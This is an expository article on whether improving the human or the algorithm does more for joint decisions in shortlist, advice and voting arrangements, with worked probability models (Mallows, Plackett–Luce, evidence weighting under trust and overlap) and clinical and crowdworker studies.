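# Whether a more accurate human or a more accurate algorithm does more to improve their joint decisions

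## Joint decisions and three ways to ask which partner matters more

In many kinds of work, a person and an algorithm now contribute to the same decision. Software ranks job applicants before a manager interviews them, suggests routes to a driver, or proposes a diagnosis to a doctor. Research on human-algorithm collaboration, which draws on computer science, economics and psychology, compares how well such pairs decide with how well the person or the algorithm decides alone. It also bears on whether to improve the algorithm or the person next.

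In *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023) describe a doctor, Alice, who works with an algorithm to pick one diagnosis out of several. Alice has talked with the patient, and the algorithm has learned from a large amount of data. Each is sometimes wrong, but because they work from somewhat different information, they will not always be wrong together. *Joint accuracy* is the probability that the two together reach the correct diagnosis or, where the options differ only in quality, the best one. *Complementarity* means that joint accuracy is strictly higher than both Alice's accuracy alone and the algorithm's alone.

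In a study of ophthalmologists, one group met both conditions and another met only one. Sevgi, Antaki and colleagues (2025), in *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology*, gave 100 written eye cases to nine ophthalmologists. The doctors recorded their own diagnoses, read the output of AMIE, a medical language model from Google, and then revised their answers if they wished. AMIE's first choice was right in 83% of cases. The subspecialty fellows improved from 78% to 86%, which is complementarity because the result exceeds both their own initial accuracy and AMIE's. The residents, who were surprisingly the most accurate group at the start, went from 90% to 89%, so they still beat AMIE but did slightly worse than they had without it. Each group answered each case once, so one percentage point is one case, and the fellows' margin over AMIE is only three cases.

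Complementarity is a yes-or-no property, so it doesn't show how much a pair gains or how accurate the pair is. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) measures the gain by subtracting the better partner's accuracy from the joint accuracy. By that measure the fellows gained 3 points. In *EpiScreen* (2026), a study of epilepsy detection from health records, senior neurologists scored 81.7% alone, the model scored 81.0%, and the neurologists with the model's help scored 89.3%, a gain of 7.6 points. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, add that two poor partners can be complementary just by being less bad together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, found that on average combinations do worse than the better of the two alone.

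### Three arrangements

"Deciding together" covers several procedures, and they limit joint accuracy in different ways.

In the shortlist arrangement, the algorithm passes k of n options to the human, who picks one. The algorithm effectively decides alone when k = 1 and gives no help when k = n. Donahue (2023), in a plain-language summary of *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, describes a hiring manager with 500 applications and time for ten interviews, who lets a program choose the ten. The manager cannot hire someone the program left out, so joint accuracy cannot exceed the share of cases in which the right option is on the list. AMIE's top three diagnoses included the correct one in 92% of the eye cases, so a doctor who had to choose from those three could not have scored above 92%.

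Sevgi and colleagues imposed no such restriction. Their doctors could keep a diagnosis that AMIE had never mentioned. This is an advice arrangement, in which the human weighs the algorithm's view against their own. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) model this arrangement for a question with two possible answers in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. Each partner's evidence becomes a number whose sign shows which answer it favours and whose size shows how strong it is. The human multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and chooses the answer that matches the sign of the total. How well the pair does depends on the weights as well as the evidence. If the human gives the algorithm no weight, its evidence has no effect on the decision, and if they give it nearly all the weight, its evidence mostly determines the decision.

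Advice can also lead to an answer that neither partner started with. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, reanalysed a study in which orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures on X-rays, first alone and then with an AI's reading to consult. The doctors were right 79% of the time alone, the AI 78%, and the doctors with the AI 88%. The final answer was right in ten readings where the doctor's first answer and the AI's were both wrong, and wrong in sixteen where both were right.

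In the remaining arrangement, each partner answers without seeing the other's answer, and a fixed rule combines the two. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) is named after one such procedure. If the first human and the machine agree, their answer stands; if they disagree, a second human breaks the tie. If the question has two possible answers, all three are right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, the first human and the machine agree on the right answer in 64% of cases and disagree in 32%. The second human settles 80% of those disagreements correctly, which adds 25.6 points, for a joint accuracy of 89.6%. Because the first human commits before seeing the machine's answer, this design avoids *anchoring*, the pull of an algorithm's output on a person's own judgment. It also uses a second person, so its gain over one human is not all due to the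 machine.

A rule that can only choose between two existing answers also has a maximum accuracy, which is the share of cases in which at least one of them is right. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured this maximum on 3,957 questions of the sort that people face when they check the behaviour of AI systems. Small committees of human raters were right on 62.5% and the AI on 65.3%. A rule that picked the right answer whenever either side had it would have reached 78.0%, but achieving this requires a way to tell which of two conflicting answers to believe. Some authors nevertheless define complementarity by what is possible. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) requires only that some combining rule exists that would beat both partners. Donahue and colleagues, like Ferrario and colleagues, use a stricter definition,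 in which the procedure actually in use has to beat both.

### Three questions that sound like one

Someone who says that the human matters more than the algorithm, or the reverse, may be answering any of three questions.

**Which partner adds more when improved by the same amount?** A hospital faces this question when it already has its doctors and its software and can afford to upgrade one of them. Answering it means comparing the partners' *marginal gains*. A partner's marginal gain is the rise in joint accuracy from a small improvement in that partner while the other stays the same.

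This differs from how much the algorithm adds by being there at all. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define the latter as the value of the best decision the human could make with the algorithm's information, minus the value of the best decision without it. They prove that it can be any multiple of what the algorithm is worth on its own, from zero upwards. An algorithm that repeats what the doctor already knows adds almost nothing, however accurate it is. The multiple can be very large when a disease is very rare and neither the doctor's evidence nor the algorithm's is enough to justify treatment, but the two together are.

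**If one partner is stronger, which should it be?** Here the two levels of accuracy are fixed, and the only choice is which partner gets the higher one. A clinic planning a new service might compare specialists using mediocre software with junior doctors using excellent software. These are two quite different teams, whereas a marginal gain concerns a small change to one existing team.

**How much weaker can a partner be and still help?** The benchmark is now the stronger partner working alone. A hospital with a very good algorithm might ask whether a junior doctor's review still raises accuracy, or whether *automation*, letting the algorithm decide alone, would be better. The answer is a threshold level of accuracy, below which the weaker partner makes the joint decision less accurate than the stronger partner's own.

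One pair can give three different-looking answers. In the shortlist model of Donahue and colleagues, an *accuracy parameter*, written φ, sets how close a partner's ranking of the options tends to be to the true ranking, and higher is better. Suppose there are three options, two of which reach the shortlist, and that the doctor has φ = 2 and the algorithm φ = 1. Putting these values into the model's formulas gives the following:

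| | Probability of picking the best option |
|---|---|
| Doctor alone, seeing all three options | 86.7% |
| Algorithm alone | 66.5% |
| Together, as described | 82.3% |
| Together, with the two values of φ swapped | 73.3% |

The doctor should be the stronger partner, since the swap lowers joint accuracy by nine points. But the algorithm is too weak to help, because a doctor able to look at all three options would do better without it. If someone can raise one partner's φ by 0.1, improving the algorithm is the better choice, because it raises joint accuracy by 1.0 point, compared with 0.8 for improving the doctor. Which partner matters more therefore depends on which of these questions is asked.

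### Equal in what unit?

The last of those results depends on treating a 0.1 increase in φ as the same improvement for both partners. That increase raises the algorithm's solo accuracy by 2.7 percentage points but the doctor's by only 1.2, because the doctor is closer to perfect. If each partner's solo accuracy instead rises by one percentage point, the order reverses for the same pair and procedure. The doctor's improvement then adds about 0.64 percentage points to joint accuracy, and the algorithm's adds about 0.39.

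The same thing happens outside shortlists. Kong and colleagues measure each partner by a capability, τ, which stands for the amount of evidence the partner has. A partner's solo accuracy is Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the function that turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. A doctor with τ = 4 is right 92.1% of the time, and an algorithm with τ = 1 is right 76.0% of the time. If their evidence does not overlap and the doctor weighs it ideally, their capabilities add up, and joint accuracy is Φ(√(5/2)), or 94.3%. One more unit of τ raises it to 95.8%, whichever partner receives the unit, so neither partner matters more when improvement is measured in τ. But that unit would raise the doctor's solo accuracy by 2.2 points and the algorithm's by 8.1, so the doctor's improvement looks nearly four times as valuable per percentage point. If the algorithm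 had been the stronger partner, its improvement would have looked more valuable instead. Measuring per percentage point favours the stronger partner in this example because that partner needs a larger increase in τ to gain each point.

Taking cost into account can change the order again. In the shortlist example, a one-point gain in the doctor's accuracy improves the pair's decisions about 1.6 times as much as a one-point gain in the algorithm's. If the doctor's gain also costs more than 1.6 times as much, the budget should go to the algorithm. The comparison is rarely that simple, because training one doctor improves only that doctor's decisions, while a software update can reach everyone who uses the algorithm. Ferrario and colleagues point out that keeping up good teamwork also takes mental effort, extra training and monitoring, and slows decisions. They object that the usual test for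 complementarity counts none of this.

### Three views

One view is that the human's accuracy matters more, because the human has the final say and the algorithm can only make sure that the best option is on the list, as Donahue puts it. Another is that the algorithm's accuracy matters more, because a strong enough algorithm does better alone than with a human who uses its advice imperfectly, a result that Kong and colleagues derive from their model. A third is that *error overlap*, the degree to which the two err on the same cases or rely on the same evidence, matters more than the accuracy of either. Campagner and colleagues and *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) both argue along these lines.

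## The view that the human's accuracy matters more

Most of the formal support for this view comes from the shortlist model of Donahue and colleagues. The algorithm only has to put the best option on the shortlist, not rank it first. The human has to pick that option from the list, and nobody corrects a wrong pick, so the human has less room for error. Working through the model by hand with three options and a shortlist of two shows that, past a certain point, a more accurate algorithm makes the pair's decisions slightly worse, an effect Donahue and colleagues overlooked.

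### The model

There are n options with a true order from best to worst, and the pair succeeds only if it picks the best one. The human and the algorithm each rank all the options. The algorithm then gives the human its top k without revealing their order, and the human picks whichever of these they ranked highest.

Two assumptions do a lot of work. The human cannot go back to an option that the algorithm left out, and the two rankings are independent, so a mistake in one makes no mistake in the other more or less likely. (That rules out anchoring, which Donahue and colleagues treat separately.)

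Both rankings come from the Mallows model, which Colin Mallows introduced in 1957. It measures how wrong a ranking is by counting *inversions*, the pairs of options in the wrong order. The probability of a ranking is proportional to exp(−φ × number of inversions), where φ is the accuracy parameter, so each extra inversion multiplies the probability by q = exp(−φ). When φ = 0, q is 1 and every ranking is equally likely, which is pure guessing. As φ grows, q approaches zero and the probability of the true ranking approaches 1.

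With three options there are only six possible rankings. In the table, 1 is the best option, 2 the second-best and 3 the worst.

| Ranking | Inversions | Relative weight | Probability at φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-2-3 | 0 | 1 | 48.6% |
| 1-3-2 | 1 | q | 17.9% |
| 2-1-3 | 1 | q | 17.9% |
| 2-3-1 | 2 | q² | 6.6% |
| 3-1-2 | 2 | q² | 6.6% |
| 3-2-1 | 3 | q³ | 2.4% |

### Joint accuracy with three options

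Someone working alone picks the best option if their ranking is 1-2-3 or 1-3-2. Those two rankings have a combined weight of 1 + q, and all six together weigh (1 + q)(1 + q + q²). Dividing one by the other gives

solo accuracy = 1 / (1 + q + q²).

At φ = 1 this is 66.5%.

When the pair works together with k = 2, the algorithm drops the option it ranks last. Summing the weights in the table gives the shortlists {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} in the proportions 1 : q : q². At φ = 1, the human gets the best option with the second-best 66.5% of the time and with the worst 24.5% of the time. In the remaining 9.0% of cases the best option is missing, so the pair fails whichever option the human picks.

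The human's chance of then choosing the best option depends on the alternative. A human with φ = 1 prefers the best option to the second-best 73.1% of the time, and to the worst 84.4% of the time. Weighting these rates by how often each alternative comes up, we find that the human and algorithm together are right in 0.665 × 0.731 + 0.245 × 0.844 = 69.3% of cases. This is complementarity, since each alone is right in 66.5% of cases.

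To let the two differ, write q_a for the algorithm's q and q_h for the human's. The human beats the second-best option with probability 1/(1 + q_h), and beats the worst with probability (1 + 2q_h) / [(1 + q_h)(1 + q_h + q_h²)]. Weighting these by how often each shortlist occurs gives

joint accuracy = [1 + q_a(1 + 2q_h)/(1 + q_h + q_h²)] / [(1 + q_a + q_a²)(1 + q_h)].

This is a tidier form of the expression that Donahue and colleagues obtain by listing every combination of the two rankings.

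### Why equally accurate partners always gain

The gain from 66.5% to 69.3% is an instance of a general result. Donahue and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that two partners with the same φ always achieve complementarity when the shortlist has two options chosen from three or more.

The proof compares the pair with the algorithm alone. A good event is one in which the pair picks the best option and the algorithm alone would not have, and a bad event is the reverse. The pair is more accurate than the algorithm if the total probability of good events is higher than that of bad events. The pair is then also more accurate than the human alone, who is exactly as accurate as the algorithm.

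Good and bad events can be paired one to one by swapping two options in both partners' rankings, the best option and the one that the algorithm wrongly ranked first. This swap turns any good event into a bad event, and every bad event comes from exactly one good event. The remaining step is to count inversions before and after the swap.

In a good event, the algorithm ranks the best option second, because only two options make the list and the best one isn't first. The exchange therefore swaps two neighbours in the algorithm's ranking and removes exactly one inversion. The human picked the best option because it stands above the other one in the human's ranking, so the exchange moves it down there and adds at least one inversion. The total across both rankings therefore never falls, and with equal φ each good event is at least as probable as the bad event it matches. Some good events are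 strictly more probable than their matches, so the gain is strict.

With three options there are six such matches. Five are exact ties, so all of the gain comes from the sixth. In its good event, the algorithm ranks the options 3-1-2 and the human ranks them 1-2-3, a total of two inversions. The exchange produces the bad event, in which the algorithm has 1-3-2 and the human has 3-2-1, a total of four. At φ = 1 the good event has a probability of 3.2% and the bad event 0.4%, which accounts for the whole 2.8-point gain. A human with the correct ranking can make up for an algorithm that puts the worst option first, and this is much more likely than a human with the ranking exactly backwards spoiling the algorithm's correct first choice.

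The gain that the theorem guarantees may be too small to be worthwhile. With three options, the gain is largest, at 2.8 percentage points, when each partner alone is right about 63% of the time. It falls to 0.2 points when each is right 95% of the time, and to about 0.01 points at 99%.

*Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to every shortlist length between 1 and n. In the Mallows model as Donahue and colleagues use it, errors scatter at random around the true ranking, so each partner's most likely ranking is the correct one. *Benefits to Agentic Heterogeneity in Compositional Decision Making* (Shahkar, Song and colleagues) instead lets the errors scatter around a wrong ranking, and pairs a decision-maker with an independent copy of itself. With more than three options and a shortlist of two, the pair still gains if that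 ranking puts the best option first or second. If it puts the best option in one of the bottom two places, the pair gains nothing, because a second attempt can correct random errors but not a mistaken ranking that both partners share.

### Improving one partner at a time

If both partners start at φ = 1 and only one improves, a given increase in φ raises solo accuracy by the same amount whichever partner it is. The comparison therefore doesn't depend on whether improvement is measured in φ or in solo accuracy.

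| φ of the improved partner | Its solo accuracy | Joint accuracy if it is the human | Joint accuracy if it is the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 66.5% | 69.3% | 69.3% |
| 1.3 | 74.2% | 74.3% | 71.4% |
| 2.0 | 86.7% | 82.3% | 73.3% |
| 2.6 | 92.6% | 86.2% | 73.5% |
| Perfect | 100% | 91.0% | 73.1% |

At the first step, improving the human adds 5.0 points and improving the algorithm adds 2.1, and the gap then widens. A perfect human would miss the best option only in the 9.0% of cases where the algorithm leaves it off the list. A perfect algorithm would always list the best option, but the human would still choose wrongly more than a quarter of the time.

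Lemma 4 of Donahue and colleagues shows that, with three options and a shortlist of two, two unequally accurate partners do better together when the more accurate one chooses last. The proof subtracts the joint accuracy of one arrangement from that of the other. The difference is (q_a − q_h)(1 + q_a q_h) divided by a positive denominator, so it is positive exactly when the human has the smaller q and therefore the higher φ. The printed lemma has its subscripts the wrong way round and so appears to favour a stronger algorithm, but the proof and the surrounding discussion make the intended direction clear, and Donahue confirms it in the plain-language summary. The algebra doesn't depend on which partner is human, so the human's accuracy matters more in this model only because the human chooses last.

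The lemma shows which partner should be the stronger one, but not which to improve next. For the evenly matched pair at φ = 1, improving the human also helps more. One more percentage point of solo accuracy adds about 0.66 points to joint accuracy if it goes to the human, and 0.31 if it goes to the algorithm. But when the human is already close to perfect, nearly all of the remaining failures occur because the best option is missing from the list, and only the algorithm can fix those. If such a human works with an algorithm whose solo accuracy is below about 59%, an extra point improves joint accuracy more if it goes to the algorithm.

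### Why the gains from a better shortlist run out

The formula is easier to read when both partners are fairly accurate. For small q, a partner's solo error is very nearly q itself, and the joint error is approximately

q_h − q_h² − q_a q_h + q_a².

The human's error counts in full toward the joint error, while the algorithm's counts only as a square or multiplied by the human's, and both of those terms are small. This is because a fairly accurate ranking usually goes wrong by swapping the top two options. If the human makes that mistake and the second-best option is on the shortlist, the joint decision is wrong. The same mistake by the algorithm does no harm, because both options still reach the shortlist. The algorithm has to push the best option down two places to do any harm, which happens with a probability of about q_a².

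For example, if the human and the algorithm are each wrong 5% of the time alone, their joint error is 4.8%. Halving the human's error to 2.5% lowers the joint error to 2.6%, while halving the algorithm's lowers it only to 4.7%.

Donahue and colleagues explain that once the algorithm is good enough, it almost always includes the best option, so further improvement has diminishing returns. But in the last column of the table, joint accuracy peaks at 73.5%, when the algorithm's φ is near 2.6, and then falls to 73.1%. A caption in the paper describes joint accuracy as strictly increasing in both accuracy parameters, but the paper's own formula contradicts this for the algorithm's parameter.

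The cause is the term −q_a q_h, through which the algorithm's mistakes lower the joint error. A slightly unreliable algorithm sometimes drops the second-best option and keeps the worst one. That makes the human's choice easier, since a human with φ = 1 picks the best option over the worst 84.4% of the time, but over the second-best only 73.1% of the time. A perfect algorithm always presents the best option with the second-best, so the human always faces the harder choice.

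So a better algorithm includes the best option more often, but makes the human's choice harder when it does. Over most of the range of algorithm accuracy, the first effect is larger. Where joint accuracy peaks, the algorithm omits the best option in only 0.5% of cases and pairs it with the worst option in 6.9%. A perfect algorithm would include the best option in that 0.5%, but it would also turn the 6.9% into hard choices, lowering the human's chance of success in each by 11 points. Joint accuracy would fall by 0.4 points overall.

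The same thing happens with any human who is neither perfect nor guessing, and not only when there are three options. As the algorithm nears perfection, the chance of an easier rival shrinks in proportion to q_a, while the chance of omitting the best option shrinks in proportion to its square, so a little noise helps more than it hurts. With three options the loss never exceeds about 0.4 points, which is too little to matter in practice. The long flat stretch before the loss does matter, since raising the algorithm's accuracy from 87% to 93% gains this pair just 0.2 points.

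Song and colleagues also arrived at the hardest-rival effect, by asking which ranking an algorithm should aim for if its only purpose is to help a human find the best option. It should put the best option first and the others in reverse order, so that the weakest rival comes second. In their illustration, a driver choosing among three routes picks the best one 90% of the time and otherwise picks the second-best. A map that offers only the best and worst routes raises the driver's success rate to 100%. In the example with φ = 1, a noiseless algorithm of this kind would raise joint accuracy to 84.4%, compared with 73.1% for one that ranks everything correctly. Joint accuracy would also no longer decline as the algorithm nears perfection, because added noise would bring in harder rivals instead of easier ones.

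This comparison is somewhat artificial, because an algorithm that reliably identifies the best option could select it alone and be right every time. The model's result is only 73.1% because the perfect algorithm has to give two options to a human who errs. A defender of automation will take that as an argument against leaving the choice to the human.

### How weak a partner can be and still help

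Donahue and colleagues also examined when a stronger partner gains from a weaker one, again for three options and a shortlist of two. By their Lemma 2, a more accurate human and a less accurate algorithm achieve complementarity if the algorithm's φ is at least the human's φ divided by 1.3 and at least the human's φ minus 0.3. Lemma 3 covers a more accurate algorithm, for which the gap in accuracy must be much smaller. It guarantees complementarity when the algorithm's φ is up to 1% above the human's and the human's is no more than 1, though the proof covers a lead of up to 10%. It rules out complementarity when the algorithm's φ is at least 1 and exceeds the human's by 0.15 or more.

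These are convenient bounds rather than exact limits. The exact limits follow from two inequalities in the proofs. Write A for exp(φ) of the algorithm and H for exp(φ) of the human. The pair beats the human alone when

AH + A² > H + H²,

and it beats the algorithm alone when

2H² + H³ > A(1 + H + H²).

A partner with φ = 1 is right 66.5% of the time. If that partner is the algorithm, it helps a more accurate human whose solo accuracy is below about 74.5%, a lead of about 8 points. If the partner is the human, they help a more accurate algorithm only up to about 70.4%, a lead of about 4 points. An algorithm with a larger lead would do better alone.

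The imbalance grows as both partners improve. When error rates are low, a human can benefit from an algorithm that errs up to about 1.6 times as often, so a human who is wrong 1% of the time can benefit from an algorithm that is wrong 1.6% of the time. But adding a human to an algorithm that is wrong 1% of the time helps only if the human is wrong no more than about 1.01% of the time, which makes the human practically an equal. This is again because the human's errors pass straight into the joint result, and the shortlist can offset only a small part of the extra errors a weaker human makes.

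Donahue concludes from this that complementarity will probably be very hard to achieve in many of the settings where people now use AI tools, because the algorithm is already more accurate than the human. This follows if the model fits those settings, but the model fits least well where the human could never have done the whole task. Lemma 2 compares the pair with a human who ranks every option. That is realistic with three diagnoses, but the hiring manager with 500 applications cannot rank them all, so a shortlist could be well worth having even when it fails the formal test.

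### Other kinds of noise

In the Mallows model, an inversion counts the same whether the two options are nearly identical or very different in value. To check how much the results depend on this model, Donahue and colleagues repeated the analysis with a *random utility model*, in which the size of the difference matters. Each option has a true value, and each partner ranks the options by that value plus random noise, here drawn from a normal distribution. A partner with less noise is more accurate, and close options get mixed up more often than distant ones.

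Donahue and colleagues simulated ten options with a shortlist of two, varying each partner's noise separately. Whenever the two partners were equally noisy, the pair did better than either alone. The region of complementarity extended further towards accurate humans than towards accurate algorithms. In an earlier version of the paper, they also report that this region is widest where both partners are inaccurate. The main results therefore held with different noise and more options.

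However, the lopsidedness depends on how the wrong options compare with one another, and it isn't a general property of random utility models. The Plackett–Luce model is a close relative of the normal version that uses a different noise distribution (the Gumbel), and its answers can be calculated exactly. Each option gets a weight, and a partner picks an option with probability equal to its share of the total weight on offer. If, for both partners, the best of ten options has a weight of 18 and the other nine each have a weight of 1, each partner alone is right 18/27 of the time, or 66.7%.

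With a shortlist of two, the algorithm includes the best option 89.7% of the time. When it does, the human now has only one other option to reject and picks the best one 94.7% of the time (18/19). Joint accuracy is the product, 85.0%. Raising the human's solo accuracy to 75% increases joint accuracy to 86.5%, but raising the algorithm's to 75% instead increases it to 89.3%. The order of the thresholds also reverses. A 66.7% accurate algorithm helps a human whose solo accuracy is up to 88.5%, and a 66.7% accurate human helps an algorithm whose solo accuracy is up to 94.5%.

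The algorithm matters more in this case because its task is harder. It has to rank the best option above at least eight of nine rivals that are equally easy to mistake for the best, while the human only has to reject one. Since all the rivals are equally hard to reject, a better algorithm never makes the human's choice more difficult. In the Mallows model, by contrast, the second-best option is much easier to mistake for the best than the others are. It is nearly always on the list, and the human's choice between two options is then almost as hard as the original choice among all of them.

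Even with nine equal rivals, once the human and the algorithm are each right more than about 93% of the time alone, another percentage point of accuracy again helps the joint decision more if the human gains it. This is because the algorithm's chance of omitting the best option still shrinks roughly with the square of its solo error, while the human's chance of a wrong pick shrinks in proportion to theirs. As in the Mallows model, the returns to improving the algorithm diminish faster than the returns to improving the human, but the accuracy at which they become smaller depends on the number of serious rivals.

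Shahkar and colleagues tested the pattern using six open language models in place of humans. The models worked in pairs on four-option questions from MMLU, a benchmark of school and university subjects. In each pair, one model narrowed the answers to its top three and the other chose among them. Most pairs did worse than their better member alone. The exceptions tended to be pairs of similar accuracy in which the model that chose last was the more accurate, as one would expect from Lemmas 2 to 4. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because the researchers read the pattern off plots of the results and the first model only eliminated one option per question.

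Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, studied a related case, in which several language models draft answers and one draft is chosen. A varied team of models beat a single-model baseline 81% of the time when AI judges picked the draft, but only about half the time when a majority vote decided. They suggest that the quality of the selector may matter more than the variety of the drafts, although the advantage shrank by more than half when they scored the results with independent judges.

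## The view that the algorithm's accuracy matters more

In the shortlist model, the algorithm contributes only the list. When an algorithm gives advice instead, its evidence can change the final choice in every case, so the gains from a better algorithm need not run out as they do with a shortlist. Another argument for this view, which applies to any arrangement, is that improvements to algorithms spread further and arrive faster than improvements to people.

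For the evenly matched pair in the shortlist model, joint accuracy rose by 0.66 points when the human's solo accuracy improved by one point, and by 0.31 when the algorithm's did. Suppose a hospital has 200 doctors who all use the same software and see equally many patients. Improving the software by one point would add 0.31 points to each doctor's joint accuracy with it. To gain as much overall from training, the hospital would have to improve 94 of its doctors by one point each.

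Algorithms also improve quickly. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) had experts grade language models' work on business tasks, using a scale that went up to 7. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a 0.51-point rise in the grade of its unaided work. Developers were increasing that computing power about sixfold a year, which implies a rise of roughly 0.4 points a year. The best models scored above 6, while professionals working without AI averaged 3.52. A training programme seems unlikely to improve professionals by 0.4 points every year.

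Both arguments assume that a more accurate algorithm leads to better joint decisions, but this depends largely on how people use its advice.

### How evidence combines

In the advice model of Kong and colleagues, the two possible answers are initially equally likely. The evidence comes in separate pieces, or *cues*, and each partner sees some of them. A cue's *log-likelihood ratio* is the logarithm of how many times as probable the cue is under one answer as under the other. A test result that is three times as common in sick patients as in healthy ones has a log-likelihood ratio of log 3, or about 1.1, and a result equally common in both has a log-likelihood ratio of zero. Each partner adds up the log-likelihood ratios of the cues it sees, and the sum is the signed number that the human then weighs.

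The human's sum is ℓ_H and the AI's is ℓ_A. A partner's capability, τ_H or τ_A, is the average of its sum, counted as positive when it favors the correct answer. The sum has a variance of 2τ, so it favors the correct answer with probability Φ(τ/√(2τ)) = Φ(√(τ/2)), which is the solo accuracy given earlier.

The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the human also has. Trust, β, is the weight that the human puts on the AI's evidence, as a fraction of what a rational person with the same beliefs about the overlap would put on it. Full trust is β = 1, and anything lower is undertrust. People can also fail to notice that some of the evidence is shared, a mistake known as *correlation neglect*. A worker who neglects the overlap completely decides by the sign of ℓ_H + βℓ_A, and is right with probability Φ(r), where

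r = (τ_H + βτ_A) / √(2(τ_H + β²τ_A + 2βλτ_A)).

The top of the fraction is the worker's average total in the correct direction, and the bottom measures how much that total varies from case to case. The last term under the root is the extra variation from counting shared evidence twice.

### Ideal weighting favours neither partner

If the partners share no evidence (λ = 0) and the worker trusts the AI fully (β = 1), the formula reduces to

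joint accuracy = Φ(√((τ_H + τ_A)/2)).

As in the earlier example, a unit of capability helps the pair equally whichever partner gains it. Amin and colleagues find the same when the partners' evidence is independent, in a companion model where the task is to estimate a number instead of choosing an answer. They also prove that a more capable AI always helps someone who uses its evidence ideally, but helps less when that person is more expert.

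So the model gives no reason to favour improving the algorithm over improving the human, as long as people use the algorithm ideally. When people trust it too little, improving the human helps more. The table compares full trust with β = 0.285, the level that Kong and colleagues estimate from real workers. Both partners start with a capability of 1, at which each is right 76.0% of the time when working alone. Raising either partner's capability to 1.5 increases that partner's solo accuracy to 80.7%.

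| | Joint accuracy, full trust | Joint accuracy, β = 0.285 |
|---|---|---|
| Both capabilities at 1 | 84.1% | 80.9% |
| AI raised to 1.5 | 86.8% | 83.0% |
| Human raised to 1.5 | 86.8% | 84.2% |

The worker counts their own evidence in full and the AI's at little more than a quarter of its value, so improving the AI does less to improve the decision. Overtrust has the opposite effect. If the two are equally capable and β is above 1, improving the AI helps more than improving the worker.

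Differentiating the formula shows that, with independent evidence and any β other than 1, a small increase in the human's capability helps the pair more than an equal increase in the AI's exactly when τ_H is greater than βτ_A. At β = 0.285, that holds until the AI is about 3.5 times as capable as the human. But an AI that is more than 2.3 times as capable already does better alone than with this worker. So at this level of trust, improving the human helps more per unit of capability whenever the pair does better than the AI alone. Someone who holds that the algorithm matters more needs to argue either that the algorithm can be improved far more than the human or that a strong enough algorithm should decide alone.

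### How a better algorithm can make a worker less accurate

Suppose a doctor has ten equally informative cues and is right 76.0% of the time, and some software uses only one of those same cues. If the doctor treats the software's output as new evidence, the doctor gives that cue double weight. When the cue is misleading, its effect on the decision is doubled, with no new information to offset it, so joint accuracy falls to 75.2%.

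A better version of the software uses three of the ten cues. Its own accuracy rises from 58.8% to 65.1%, but the doctor now gives three cues too much weight, and joint accuracy falls further, to 74.8%. If the software used all ten, the harm would disappear, because doubling every cue's weight leaves their relative weights unchanged. The harm is greatest when the software duplicates only some of the doctor's evidence.

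Real software usually adds some new evidence too, which can outweigh the double-counting. Kong and colleagues prove that a worker who neglects overlap can do worse with an AI than without one only if λ is greater than 1 − β/2. With full trust, more than half of the AI's evidence must be duplicated for this to happen, and Amin and colleagues find the same cutoff in their model. With β = 0.285, the duplicated share has to exceed 86%, so undertrust limits the harm from redundant evidence, though it also wastes good evidence.

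For a worker who neglects overlap, the formulas give the range of AI capability in which the pair does better than either partner alone. The table shows this range as multiples of the human's capability.

| Overlap | Full trust | β = 0.285 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | up to 5.85 | up to 1.86 |
| 50% | up to 1.62 | up to 1.26 |
| 90% | 0.80 to 1.07 | 0.30 to 1.04 |

The human does best alone when the AI's accuracy is below the range, and the AI does best alone when its accuracy is above it. Kong and colleagues call these regions impairment and automation. The upper limit is finite whenever there is any overlap, so an AI that keeps improving will eventually outperform the pair if people go on using it in the same way. In Amin and colleagues' version, the range can disappear. When the human's evidence is exactly as precise as what everyone knew beforehand, the pair is never the best option once overlap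 passes 75%, however accurate the AI is.

As an AI improves, the share of its evidence that duplicates the human's doesn't necessarily fall. Both papers show that this share stays about the same if the AI picks up new cues at random from a fixed pool. Changing it requires a different source of evidence, such as a new sensor, or training aimed at what people miss. This is one reason some researchers treat error overlap as more important than either partner's accuracy.

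Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, describe another way a better AI can do harm. In their model, a worker with limited time divides effort among projects. If the worker judges the AI's capability correctly, a stronger AI always raises total output. A worker who overrates the AI puts too little effort into each project, so over some range a stronger AI lowers total output. Underrating the AI only slows the gains. This fits Kong and colleagues' finding that trusting too little can be safer than trusting too much, though here the harm comes from lost effort, not shared evidence.

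### What happened with two models of different strength

Kong and colleagues test their model on data from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025). In that study, online workers answered 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, alone and in conversation with a language model. Each worker was randomly assigned either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Both models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones.

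Kong and colleagues analyse the workers who gave their own answer and their confidence in it before consulting the AI. They keep only the conversations in which the AI recommended a definite answer, which leaves 2,199 paired observations from 315 workers. These workers were right 61.2% of the time before consulting the AI and 82.4% afterwards.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| AI's recommendation | 88.4% | 78.7% |
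| Worker with the AI | 85.1% | 79.5% |

Teams with the better model performed better. But workers with GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o's recommendations alone, which puts that pair in the automation region. The Llama teams scored 0.8 points higher than Llama alone, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

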